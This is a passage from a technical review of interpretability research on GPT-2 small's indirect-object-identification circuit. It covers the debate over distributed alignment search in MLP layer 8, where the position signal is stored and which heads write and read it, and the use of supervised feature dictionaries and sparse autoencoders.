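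The figure of 20% depends on the length of the vector, however. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Because the vector enters the formula twice, once to measure the difference and once to add it back, the effect shrinks with the square of the length, which is 0.2. A vector of length 1 in the same direction moves the output all the way to 5. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the parts to length 1, and say that this would make the true direction look even worse. The calculation gives the opposite result:

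| Direction in the three-unit network | Effect kept by the row-space part, not rescaled | Effect kept, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| third unit (true) | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 (misleading) | 40% | 100% |

The correction removes the claim that the test rejects the true direction, but the test still fails to identify the misleading one. The example network has a single output, so its row space is just the line through (0, 2, 1), and the row-space part of any direction lies on that line. In MLP layer 8, the row space has 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions. The DAS direction kept 29% of its effect there (13.5% out of 46.7%). If the code rescaled the parts as Wu and colleagues say, a short vector does not explain this loss of effect.

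Their more general point, which doesn't depend on the 20%, is that a large nullspace part alone is no reason to reject a direction. Natural inputs can vary in ways that later components ignore, so a direction that the model really uses may lie partly in the nullspace. In the example, 80% of the squared length of the true direction lies there.

### Whether the distinction depends on the choice of axes

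Wu and colleagues also argued that the three-unit network has more than one correct description. If the misleading direction becomes one of the axes, the network's output takes the form

output = x − x + x

The misleading direction supplies the first term and the original third unit supplies the last. When the input is 1, replacing either term with 5 gives an output of 5. In this description, the network contains several copies of the input, two of which cancel, and a patch along the misleading direction changes one of the copies.

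Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction in this example depends on the choice of axes. In an appendix they rotate the hidden layer so that the misleading direction becomes the first unit:

| Axes | Unit | Value for input x | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | first | x | 0 | disconnected |
| original | second | 0 | 2 | dormant |
| original | third | x | 1 | carries the input |
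| rotated | first | 0.71x | 1.41 | carries the input |
| rotated | second | −1.22x | 0 | disconnected |
| rotated | third | 0 | 1.73 | dormant |

The rotated network computes the same function as the original, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over the other. In the rotated network, the direction that looked misleading carries the input by itself. The original third unit becomes a mixture of the disconnected and dormant units, so it would be the misleading direction.

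*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines hidden pathways as parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs in a given context but influence behaviour under an intervention. It says these pathways can undermine claims about natural mechanisms, although some are harmless. Natural activations in the three-unit network always have the form (x, 0, x). The misleading patch produces (3, 2, 1) and replacing the third unit produces (1, 0, 5), so both patches create activations that never occur naturally. An unnatural activation is therefore not enough to show that a patch has misidentified the mechanism.

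Makelov and colleagues defend the distinction in GPT-2 by pointing to the boundaries between its components. The position signal can bypass the MLP and reach the name movers through the residual stream. In the small network, the third unit corresponds to this bypass and the first two correspond to the MLP's hidden layer. A rotation like the one above would have to mix the MLP's hidden values with values from the residual stream. They argue that such mixtures are poor units of explanation because heads and MLP layers have been observed to perform different functions. They concede that without this assumption the word "illusion" is much harder to justify.

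The results for MLP layer 8 have two possible explanations. The layer may play no part in transmitting the position signal, or it may contain two subspaces that both transmit it, with opposite effects that normally cancel, and the patch may change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely. Near-perfect cancellation would be a coincidence in one layer, and they predict a similar direction in every MLP layer between communicating components, so the coincidence would have to recur in all of them. The random layer also shows that such a direction can arise without learned cancellation. These arguments bear on how plausible the second explanation is but don't rule it out, and cancellation between components does occur in GPT-2 small, where negative name movers offset the name movers.

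### Four per cent or forty-seven

Wu and colleagues also questioned whether the MLP direction had any meaningful effect. Its interchange accuracy was 4.2%, while the model gets about 92% of the prompts right. Some of the same researchers had seen interchange accuracies of around 85% in earlier work on another model, Alpaca. Wu and colleagues interpreted 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. On this view there is no illusion to explain, because a researcher who relied on interchange accuracy would not have concluded that the MLP carries the position signal.

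They added that FLDD can be high without any change in behaviour. Suppose the model gives IO a probability of 0.505 and S the remaining 0.495. If a patch lowers IO's probability to 0.5025, the logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01. FLDD is then 50%, but the probabilities have barely changed and IO's is still slightly higher.

The example is arithmetically correct but far from the usual IOI case. On the test prompts of Makelov and colleagues, the average logit difference was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for IO. Removing 46.7% of that would leave about 1.8, or odds of 6 to 1. IO would still be the preferred name, but the model's confidence would be much lower. Prompts with a very small original difference could still distort the average FLDD, since FLDD divides by that difference. Reporting the change in logits alongside FLDD would show whether they do.

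Makelov and colleagues preferred FLDD because circuits usually spread a signal over several components. Four heads write the position signal and three name movers read it, so patching one component may never reverse the answer even if that component matters. If patching each of three components removed 47% of the logit difference and the effects added up, patching all three would remove about 140% and reverse the model's preference. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS on single heads in layer 8, every head had an interchange accuracy of about 0%, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. By the standard they applied to the MLP, neither of these two heads would carry position information.

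Interchange accuracy measures how often a patch is enough to change the answer, while FLDD measures how far the patch moves the model towards changing it. FLDD is therefore better suited to evaluating a single component of a distributed pathway. But neither measure can show whether the model normally uses the patched direction, so a higher interchange accuracy would not have resolved the dispute over MLP layer 8.

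Some of the reply's other criticisms have less bearing on the pathway. Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion in factual recall, where they trained a separate DAS direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that a direction trained and tested on the same pair can just learn to return the other fact's answer. This is a reasonable objection to the factual experiments, but the IOI direction worked on names and a template that were not used in training. Makelov and colleagues found overfitting on IOI when they trained on only two names, though the resulting directions in unrelated layers had small effects.

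Wu and colleagues also warned that activations can correlate with a concept without affecting the output. This weakens the evidence from plots of how the disconnected and dormant parts vary between prompts, but not the patching results, which measure causal effects directly. The reply does not discuss the experiment with random weights.

### Comparing the direction with the whole layer

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) developed a general way to measure how much of a learned direction's effect the network itself produces. They compare the direction's effect with the effect of patching the entire activation at the same place. Patching the entire activation involves no training, so a search objective cannot inflate its result.

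Their main theorem concerns first-order effects, those captured by a linear approximation. If a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the changes in the output add up to the change from patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In MLP layer 8, patching the DAS direction has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole layer has an effect of −8%, so to first order, patching the other 3,071 dimensions would have an effect of about −55%.

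The size of a learned effect also depends on the training objective. To first order, an objective that always rewards a larger effect selects the direction with the largest effect, whether or not the network normally produces one of that size. Tanyel and Ayvaz classify logit-difference objectives, like the one Makelov and colleagues used, as objectives of this kind. They show the simplest combination of a disconnected and a dormant part in a two-dimensional example. The input changes only the first coordinate, which is disconnected, and the output depends only on the second, which is dormant. Patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the diagonal between the two coordinates has an effect of 0.5.

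Tanyel and Ayvaz then tested DAS at 18,221 places in the residual streams of six models with up to about 1 billion parameters, on tasks that included IOI. With the usual cross-entropy objective, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of these places. At 4,300 places, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with one other region of the text. Most of these effects were small. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole activation, most of the excess effect disappeared.

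The training objective therefore commonly produces large learned effects. However, the study did not search inside MLP hidden layers, so it did not repeat the experiment on layer 8. Its comparison also doesn't always identify a misleading direction. In the three-unit network, patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as patching all three units. Conversely, a residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has an FLDD of 140.7%, more than the 123.6% for the entire stream at that point. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is correct.

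The comparison also does not settle the dispute between the two groups, because both explanations predict the same figure of about −55%. If MLP layer 8 plays no part, the rest of the layer offsets the direction's effect because the network never uses the dormant part. If the layer contains two cancelling subspaces, the rest offsets the effect because it includes the second subspace.

Evidence from natural inputs could better separate them. If the cancelling subspaces are part of how the model works, they may fail to cancel on some prompts, and the MLP itself may then steer the name movers. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs, as well as interventions, can activate such routes.

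### What the dispute means for the pathway

The plain patch of the whole layer is the most useful result for the S-inhibition pathway. If MLP layer 8 relayed much of the position signal, replacing its hidden values with those from a prompt with the opposite name order should have lowered the logit difference. Instead, the difference rose by 8%. This largely rules out a net contribution from this MLP on these prompts, which narrows the gap left by path patching. The patch did not test the MLPs in layers 7 and 9, which lie on parts of the same route, or whether MLP layer 8 helps transmit the token signal.

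Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the layer. They repeated the DAS search there, again found an interchange accuracy of about 4%, and inferred that the layer's activations carry hardly any information about name position. Their disagreement with Makelov and colleagues therefore leaves the 2022 account of this pathway intact. Their reply does weaken the case for using the nullspace as a general test, because a direction that the model uses can also lie largely within it.

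The MLP result matters for other research that uses DAS to trace the signal, because a direction can have a strong effect in a component that the signal normally bypasses. A strong effect therefore does not show that the signal passes through that component. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send information past the patched point at the same token position. They then recommend checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

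## Where the position variable is stored and which heads write and read it

Makelov and colleagues also searched for the position variable, which records whether the repeated name comes first or second, in the residual stream at END just after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. One method starts from what changes the name movers' attention, and the other considers only the model's answer. The two methods gave similar directions. This agreement is some of the best evidence for query composition since 2022.

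### Deriving a direction from the name movers

Leaving aside layer normalisation and a constant factor, the gap between a name mover's attention scores for the first and second names is

score(first) − score(second) = (Wx) · (k_first − k_second) = x · Wᵀ(k_first − k_second)

Here x is the residual stream at END and W is the head's query matrix. The vector Wᵀ(k_first − k_second) is the gradient of the gap, so changing x along it shifts attention between the two names more than any other change of the same length. In the earlier invented example, the keys (2, 1) and (2, −1) differ by (0, 2). Subtracting them cancels the part that marks both tokens as names and leaves only the part that marks their place.

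Makelov and colleagues averaged this gradient over many prompts and the three name movers, then rescaled it to length 1. They always compared the same two token positions. If they had instead subtracted the score for IO from the score for S, the vector would have changed sign with the order of the names, and much of it would have cancelled in the average. Averaging over many names should remove most of what is specific to any one name, so the result mainly represents position.

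They also describe a shortcut that needs no gradient. It uses the pseudoinverse of W to find the shortest change to x that moves the query exactly in the direction of the difference between the two keys. The resulting vector is the same as the gradient-based one only if W stretches every direction it reads by the same amount, but they found that the shortcut gave broadly similar results.

### Comparing it with the direction DAS finds

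The second method was DAS. As in MLP layer 8, it was trained to make the model answer as if the names were in the opposite order. DAS used no information about attention or the query matrices, but the direction it found has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity below 0.04.

The two directions can also be compared by how much of their length lies in the part of the stream that the name movers can read. Each query matrix has 64 rows, so the three name movers together read at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. A random vector would have about half its length in this subspace. The gradient direction has 98% of its length there, which follows almost automatically from how the researchers built it. The DAS direction has 91%, which is more informative because nothing in the training required it.

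The researchers then patched each direction between prompts with opposite name orders, and repeated the patch with only the part of the direction inside or outside this subspace:

| What the patch replaces at END after layer 8 | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| DAS direction, part the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
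| DAS direction, remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| gradient direction, part the name movers read | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| gradient direction, remaining part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Patching only the part of the DAS direction that the name movers read kept 91% of the full direction's effect. The equivalent patch in MLP layer 8 kept only 29%.

The result for the whole stream also agrees with the 2022 study. When Wang and colleagues inverted only the position signal in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, the FLDD was 128%, although on different prompts. Replacing everything the model has computed at END by layer 8 therefore has about the same effect as replacing the outputs of these four heads.

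The 140.7% figure overstates the effect position normally has in the model, because the training objective rewarded the largest possible effect. With 100 dimensions instead of one, FLDD rose to 190% and interchange accuracy to 89%. Splitting those dimensions by whether name mover 9.9 can read them, and patching both sets, left the results almost unchanged at 200% and 86%, whereas the same procedure had removed most of the effect in MLP layer 8.

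Makelov and colleagues suggest that the DAS direction outperforms the gradient direction because it can influence all the later heads, including the backup name movers, while the gradient direction is based on only three of them. This would also explain why the two directions are similar but not identical.

### Which components write to the direction

To find the source of the variable, the researchers calculated the dot product of the DAS direction with the output of every head and MLP layer at END. Most values were low. The S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose values differed between the two name orders.

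Path patching did not settle whether the signal passes through an MLP on its way to the name movers. If the MLPs in layers 7 and 8 produced the position signal that the name movers read, their outputs should change along this direction when the names change places. The low values suggest that most of the signal enters the residual stream directly from the S-inhibition heads, without further processing. No later MLP can change the signal before name movers 9.6 and 9.9 read it, but name mover 10.0 could still receive part of it through the MLP in layer 9.

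The evidence now covers each step of query composition. The S-inhibition heads write a value that depends on name order, and they write it along a direction close to the one that moves the name movers' attention. Changing the value along that direction reverses the model's answer. The patch acts only at END, so it can move a name mover's attention from one name to the other only through the query.

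This evidence does not show how much of the change in the answer passes through the three name movers, because other heads also read from the same 192 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found that the query matrices of all the heads in layers 9 to 11 together read from the entire stream. Patching the direction into the name movers' queries alone would separate their contribution from the other heads'.

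The researchers also examined passages of ordinary web text where the direction was unusually active, and published examples of how removing it changed the name movers' attention. Because they were selected, these examples can show that the direction works outside IOI prompts, but not how often it does.

### Tracing the variable layer by layer

Wu and colleagues confirmed this location in their reply. They trained a separate DAS direction at each of seven places in every layer at END, using 200 pairs of prompts, and tested the directions on a sentence template that did not appear in training. Interchange accuracy rose sharply in layer 8:

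| Place at END | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| residual stream entering layer 8 | 11% |
| combined output of layer 8's attention heads | 48% |
| residual stream leaving layer 8 | 69% |

The inputs and outputs of the MLP layers stayed near 0% in every layer. Layer 7 showed a rise similar to layer 8's, but smaller, and the attention outputs of layers after 8 had no measurable position information. The 2022 account predicts this pattern if two heads in layer 7 and two in layer 8 write the signal.

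Wu and colleagues also tried a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to use. It did about as well as a single direction, so extra dimensions did not help much in their setup.

They then looked for the heads responsible by training DAS on the outputs of all the heads in layer 8 except one, leaving out each head in turn. Accuracy fell most without 8.6 or 8.10. In layer 7, it fell most without 7.9 or 7.3. The test therefore picked out the same four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found with a different method.

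Heads 8.6 and 8.10 each had about 0% accuracy alone and less than 20% together, and accuracy increased as the researchers added other heads from layer 8. They concluded that the information is widely distributed and that all the heads in the layer matter.

The heads that read the signal showed a similar pattern. When the researchers left out one layer 9 head at a time, accuracy fell most without name mover 9.9, both for the position variable at the heads' query inputs and for the IO name in their outputs. But 9.9 could not supply the right name alone, and it took up to 11 of the layer's 12 heads to match the result for the whole layer.

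These results qualify the 2022 account, because other heads in layer 8 may add to the signal and the two named heads may only be its largest sources. But adding heads gives the search more dimensions in which to find an effect, so part of the increase could come from the method. The 0% for single heads doesn't count against the account, which attributes the signal to four heads together.

### How many heads are enough

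He and colleagues replaced the complete outputs of sets of heads instead of using learned directions. Each pair of prompts had the same two names in the same order but repeated a different one, so their answers differed. They ran one prompt with some heads' outputs at END taken from the other, and counted a success if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They selected the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 combinations of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tested each of the model's 144 heads individually and in every possible pair.

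| Number of heads replaced | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 99.7% |

The best set of three is 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, all S-inhibition heads. The fourth S-inhibition head, 7.3, contributed least when Wang and colleagues restored the S-inhibition heads to their circuit one at a time. No other set of three from the 14 candidate heads had a success rate above 90%. The candidates included name movers 9.9 and 10.0 and several backup name movers, but not name mover 9.6, so the study did not test the three name movers as a set.

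The pairs in this experiment change both the position signal and the token signal, whereas Wu and colleagues looked for position alone. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If each S-inhibition head supplied a quarter of the change that Wang and colleagues measured when they reversed the signals in all four, the average logit difference would be:

| S-inhibition heads changed | Position reversed | Both signals reversed |
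|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −3.2 |

Changing one head leaves the model clearly favouring IO, whether both signals are reversed or only position. Changing two heads and reversing both signals leaves the names nearly tied, which fits a success rate of 47%. If only position is reversed in the two heads, IO keeps a lead of 1.3, which fits the result of under 20% for 8.6 and 8.10. The heads do not contribute equally, and the two studies used different prompts and interventions. Even so, adding the signal across four heads is enough to explain why changing a single head appears to do nothing.

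The claim that three heads suffice depends on the threshold of 90%, which the best set exceeds by only half a percentage point. At a threshold of 95%, four of GPT-2 small's 14 candidate heads are needed. He and colleagues developed a statistical test for claims that a set of heads suffices, which limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. In GPT-2 small, the test needed a median of about 94,000 interventions to confirm the three-head claim. Reading success rates directly off a sample is much less reliable. Across the six models in this part of the study, rates read from 100 prompts led to claims that were wrong by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

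The number of heads also varies between models that perform equally well. In each of five models with the same architecture but different random seeds, exactly one pair of heads exceeded 90%. The pair was 8.4 and 10.10 in one model, and 8.7 and 9.0 in another. The swap does not show whether both heads in such a pair write a signal or one writes it and the other copies a name. Neither the task nor the architecture therefore requires the signal to be spread over at least three heads, as it is in this particular GPT-2 small.

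These swaps, like the 2022 signal experiment, do not show how much of the heads' effect on the answer passes through the name movers' queries.

### Algorithmic cores at S2 and END

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for the smallest subspaces that carry the task, without regard to which heads produce them. The method, Algorithmic Core Extraction, works as follows for IOI:

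1. Take pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats, and record how the residual stream at a chosen position differs within each pair.
2. Record the gradient of the logit gap between the two names with respect to the same part of the stream.
3. Multiply the matrix of differences by the matrix of gradients, and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the stream both varies and affects the answer.
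4. Keep the leading directions as the core, and choose their number by testing what happens when the core changes.

The directions are combinations of naturally occurring differences, which limits the scope for the problem found in MLP layer 8. In the three-unit network from that dispute, the method would return (1, 0, 1)/√2, the line containing all the natural activations. A swap along this line always gives a state that the network can reach by itself.

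In GPT-2 small, the method selected a 14-dimensional core at S2 after layer 5 and a two-dimensional core at END after layer 8. (Schiffman counts from 1 and calls these layers 6 and 9.) The END core is at the same place where Makelov and colleagues found their two directions, and the S-inhibition heads lie between the two cores. Schiffman tested the cores on the 15 templates from the 2022 study. The AUC score is 1 when the model distinguishes the two answers perfectly, 0.5 at chance and 0 when its preferences are fully reversed.

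| Intervention in GPT-2 small | AUC |
|---|---|
| keep only the two cores, set everything else at S2 and END to its average | 1.000 |
| set both cores to their averages | 0.547 |
| flip the S2 core about its average | 0.001 |
| flip the END core about its average | 0.037 |

Changing a two-dimensional subspace at END is enough to reverse the model's answer. Two dimensions can hardly encode which of dozens of names is repeated, so the subspace probably encodes mostly position. This agrees with the 2022 finding that reversing the position signal alone makes the model favour the wrong name.

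Removing the END core has much less effect than flipping it. On the prompts Schiffman used to select the cores, removing only the END core left an AUC of 0.83, while removing only the S2 core lowered the AUC to 0.52. In an earlier search that considered only END, a seven-dimensional core at the same layer could reverse the answer, but removing it left an AUC of 0.951. Schiffman infers that the computation is spread over several places.

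The 2022 coefficients suggest another explanation. If removing the core sets the position signal to zero but leaves the token signal intact, the formula predicts a logit difference of about 1 in favour of IO, so the model would still usually choose correctly. Later heads that read directly from S2 could also help. Under either explanation, the position signal can dominate normal behaviour without being necessary for the right answer.

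In GPT-2 small, the location of the cores matters more than the method used to find them. Principal components, which capture the largest variation in the stream regardless of its effect on the answer, did nearly as well with the same number of dimensions. Flipping the principal components gave an AUC of 0.03 at S2 and 0.15 at END, compared with 0.02 and 0.08 for the cores on the same prompts. Removing them was somewhat less disruptive than removing the cores, with an AUC of 0.64 compared with 0.53. Random subspaces had almost no effect. The new method had a clearer advantage in larger models.

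Schiffman also fitted a linear map from the S2 core to the END core, using only differences that occur naturally between prompts. When Schiffman swapped the S2 core between the prompts of a pair, the map predicted 87% of the resulting change in the END core in GPT-2 small. A map fitted on shuffled pairs predicted 2%. This result would be expected if the S-inhibition heads mostly copy information from S2 to END, but the map doesn't identify the heads, and any component in layers 6 to 8 could contribute.

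The S2 results may help explain why Wu and colleagues found almost no position information at any token before END. A single direction across all 16 earlier tokens had an interchange accuracy of only 3% at layer 7. If S2 held no position information, the S-inhibition heads would have nothing to copy from it. But Schiffman found that a single direction at S2 could not reliably reverse the answer in the six models tested. Reversal required adding an average difference between the paired prompts to the difference between the two names. Wu and colleagues looked for one direction that carried position alone, so they could have missed information that the model stores at S2 in several dimensions and combines with the name.

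Schiffman found similar pairs of cores in five other models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 8 to 32 billion parameters. A linear map taken from one model and adapted to another predicted 60% of the change at END on average, compared with 77% for each model's own map. Many models may therefore carry information from the repeated name to the end of the prompt, even though the heads that do it differ.

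### Why the search must be limited

DAS and Schiffman's method both assume that the model stores the variable linearly, as a direction or subspace. A search without this assumption might find variables that the model encodes non-linearly, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it would prove almost nothing. They reached interchange accuracies of over 80% in untrained, randomly initialised models by using non-linear maps between a model's activations and a hypothesised variable.

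This can happen in the IOI task if the stream at END still contains enough information to identify the whole prompt. A sufficiently flexible map could compute from it which name repeats and use the result as the "position variable". It could then convert any change in that variable into whatever activation produces the desired answer. The map would be doing the task itself, and its success would not be evidence about the S-inhibition heads. The dilemma in the paper's title is between allowing such maps and restricting the search to linear ones, which can miss information that the model uses.

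An independent reason to choose linear maps applies at the final step of this pathway. A name mover computes its query by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, after a normalisation step that is close to linear on these prompts, so a variable that steers its attention through the query must be available in a nearly linear form when the head reads it. This argument doesn't apply at S2 or inside an MLP layer, where later non-linear steps could still decode a more complicated representation. The head swaps by He and colleagues don't depend on any choice of map, since they replace whole outputs.

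## Supervised dictionaries and sparse autoencoders at the same locations

Each search for the position variable looked for one direction or a small subspace, and left the rest of the activation unexplained. A fuller account would write the whole activation as a sum of a few parts with known meanings. A researcher could then change one part without changing the others, and calculate which parts of a name mover's query interact with which parts of a key. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who also found the misleading direction in MLP layer 8, broke down activations this way for all 26 heads of the 2022 circuit in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They call their sets of vectors supervised feature dictionaries because they fitted the vectors using labels for each prompt.

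### One vector for each attribute value

Three attributes describe a prompt: the IO name, the S name, and Pos, which records whether IO comes first or second. At a given place in the model, such as the output of head 8.6 at END, the activation is modelled as

activation ≈ mean + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

With 216 names, the dictionary for one location holds 434 vectors, but each prompt uses only three. The vectors are never scaled, on the assumption that a name is either repeated or not.

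The simplest way to find a vector is to average the activations over all prompts with a given attribute value and subtract the overall mean:

u(S = John) = mean over prompts where S is John − mean over all prompts

Take an invented S-inhibition head whose output has two numbers:

| Prompt | Output |
|---|---|
| S is John, IO first | (5, 3) |
| S is John, IO second | (1, 3) |
| S is Anna, IO first | (5, 1) |
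| S is Anna, IO second | (1, 1) |

If the four types are equally common, the overall mean is (3, 2). The average for John is (3, 3), so John's vector is (0, 1). The average for "IO first" is (5, 2), so its vector is (2, 0), and the vector for "IO second" is (−2, 0). Adding the mean, John's vector and the "IO first" vector gives (5, 3), as in the first row. Subtracting (2, 0) and adding (−2, 0) changes the position but keeps the name. This gives (1, 3), which matches what the head writes when S is John and IO comes second.

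Averaging gives inaccurate vectors when attributes are correlated. If IO comes first in three quarters of the John prompts and second in three quarters of the Anna prompts, John's vector becomes (1, 1) and the vector for "IO first" becomes (2, 0.5), because each average includes part of the other attribute's effect. Adding both to the mean gives (6, 3.5), which overshoots the actual activation. Least squares instead chooses all the vectors jointly to minimise the squared reconstruction error, and in this case recovers (0, 1) and (2, 0). Names and order vary almost independently in the IOI prompts, so Makelov and colleagues mainly used averages, but they recommend least squares for other tasks.

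Neither method uses the model's output. That removes the problem found in MLP layer 8, because a dormant part contributes almost nothing to a difference between averages. The opposite error is still possible, and only an intervention can rule it out, because an average can pick up information that the model stores but doesn't use.

The choice of attributes affects how well a dictionary approximates the model's behaviour. One with separate attributes for the first, second and third names approximated it poorly. Another paired every name with its position, so John could have quite different vectors as the first and second name. It reproduced the simpler dictionary, which has separate vectors for names and positions, because moving a name from one position to the other changed the activation in a similar direction whatever the name was. This supports the 2022 study's treatment of position and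 token as separate signals that add up.

### Swapping one vector for another

The researchers fitted the vectors on 20,000 prompts and tested them on 5,000 others, intervening on whole groups of heads at once. In the first test, they replaced the real activations with their three-vector reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task. In the second, they removed the reconstruction, leaving only the mean and the error. If the error contains nothing relevant to the task, this should reduce performance as much as mean ablation does. The dictionaries did well on both tests throughout the circuit.

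The edits are a more demanding test. Each one subtracts the vector for the current value of an attribute and adds the vector for another value. The benchmark is a patch that inserts the true activations from a prompt differing only in that attribute, and an edit succeeds if it leads to the same top prediction as the patch. What should happen depends on the place:

| Place of the edit | Expected effect of changing IO | Expected effect of changing S or Pos |
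|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition outputs | none | lower logit difference |
| name mover queries and keys together | unclear | little, since queries and keys still match |
| name mover outputs | a different answer | little |

The edits agreed with the benchmark on more than 80% of prompts for every attribute and group of heads, including the S-inhibition outputs and the name mover queries.

This figure means little for the S attribute. If an edit changes John to Mike in the S-inhibition outputs, the position signal still steers the name movers away from John, and the model still answers Mary, much as it did in the 2022 experiment when the token signal carried a random name. Makelov and colleagues found that making no edit often agreed with the benchmark almost as well as making the edit did. The test is therefore informative about the position signal but has little power to detect errors in the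 token signal.

Because the benchmark changes only one attribute, it also exposes side effects on the others, provided they are large enough to alter the top prediction. A second measure records how much of the activation an edit replaces. If r is the reconstruction minus the mean, the weight of a vector u is

weight = (u · r) / (r · r)

and the weights add up to 1. In the invented head, r is (2, 1) for the first row, so the position vector has a weight of 0.8 and John's vector 0.2. Swapping the position there replaces most of what the head writes, and a search that found a larger edit with the same effect would have isolated the position less cleanly.

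The researchers calculated all the edits in advance and inserted them together. When they edited the heads in sequence instead, an edit in layer 9 had already changed the activations in layer 10 before the second edit, so the same change could be made twice. This issue affects any experiment of this kind.

### Which features set a name mover's attention

The dictionaries also allow a direct look at query composition. An attention score is a dot product divided by 8, so if the query and the key are each a sum of parts, the score is a sum of products:

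score ≈ (1/8) Σ (query part i) · (key part j)

The query and the key each have a mean and three attribute vectors, which gives 16 pairwise products. Most could in principle be large, but under the 2022 account, only those that compare the repeated name with the name at a position, or the position signal with the position of a name, should matter much.

For name mover 10.0, most of the products cluster around zero. Apart from the interaction between the two means, Makelov and colleagues found three that do not:

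- the S vector in the query with the S vector in the key at S1;
- the Pos vector in the query with the Pos vector in the key, at both S1 and IO;
- the IO vector in the query with the IO vector in the key at IO, which lowers the score.

The key-side labels need some care because the key at S1 comes before the repetition, so it can only encode that the token is John and whether he is the first or second name. The product of the S vectors therefore compares "John is repeated" with "this token is John".

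The Pos product works the same way. Let the query's position part be +1 when IO comes first and −1 when IO comes second, and let the key's be +1 for the first name and −1 for the second. The product is then +1 at IO and −1 at S1 in both name orders, as needed to steer attention away from S1.

The 2022 account did not include the third product. Head 10.0 attends less to both names because of their identity, so Makelov and colleagues conclude that it uses only position to tell them apart. In name movers 9.6 and 9.9, IO's identity does not reduce attention to it.

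The researchers calculated how much earlier heads' outputs at END contribute directly to each part of 10.0's query. The S-inhibition heads contribute their Pos and S vectors, while their IO vectors make no significant contribution. The IO part comes from 9.6 and 9.9, which have already copied Mary. Head 10.0 thus attends less to a name that earlier name movers have copied, much as the backup heads do. This also explains why Ahmad and colleagues found that 10.0 contributes more when 9.6 and 9.9 weaken.

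This experiment tests the original claim about queries more directly than any other. It shows that the S-inhibition heads write position and name into a name mover's query, and that these attributes interact with the corresponding ones in the keys. However, the researchers calculated the query-key products from fitted vectors and did not remove individual products to test their effect on the answer. They also traced the sources of the query only for head 10.0, which runs after the other two name movers.

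*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) supplies some of the missing causal evidence. It breaks GPT-2's attention scores down into low-dimensional signals passed between heads, and likewise finds that a few terms usually account for a score. Those signals causally affected the heads' attention and the model's ability to do the IOI task.

### What an autoencoder finds without labels

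A supervised dictionary contains only the attributes a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets no labels. It computes the strengths f of a large number of features from an activation a, and rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

reconstruction = b + Σ f_j d_j

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and d_j is the direction of feature j. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which keeps most features at zero. If position is a real unit of the model's computation, one might expect an SAE to find it without supervision.

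Makelov and colleagues trained one group of SAEs on IOI prompts and another on OpenWebText, a collection of general web text. To edit an attribute, they searched separately for each prompt for the features to remove and add that would bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the changed prompt. This makes the test easier for the SAEs to pass, because different prompts can use different features and the features need no interpretation.

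With two to six features, the SAEs trained on IOI could edit Pos and, to a small extent, IO. They failed to edit S in the name movers' queries. The SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 features or more to have any clear effect, and the edits sometimes replaced almost the whole reconstruction. In a control, SAEs trained on IOI with feature directions fixed at random did about as well as the web-text ones.

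Many features were still easy to interpret and matched the roles of their heads. Induction heads had features for the order of the names, and name mover outputs had features for particular IO names. S-inhibition head 7.3 was the only head in the circuit with many features for gender, which may be related to how little it contributes to the task.

Two peculiarities of SAE training limit what we can conclude from a missing feature. The researchers call the first one occlusion. The queries of head 10.0 contain both the IO name and the S name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. SAEs of up to 8,192 features, trained on 100,000 prompts, often had a feature for every IO name but never had recognisable features for more than 22 S names, although the supervised vectors for IO are only slightly longer than those for S. When the researchers shrank the IO part of the activations,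 more S features appeared, so the SAEs had been missing information that was in the activations and that the model used.

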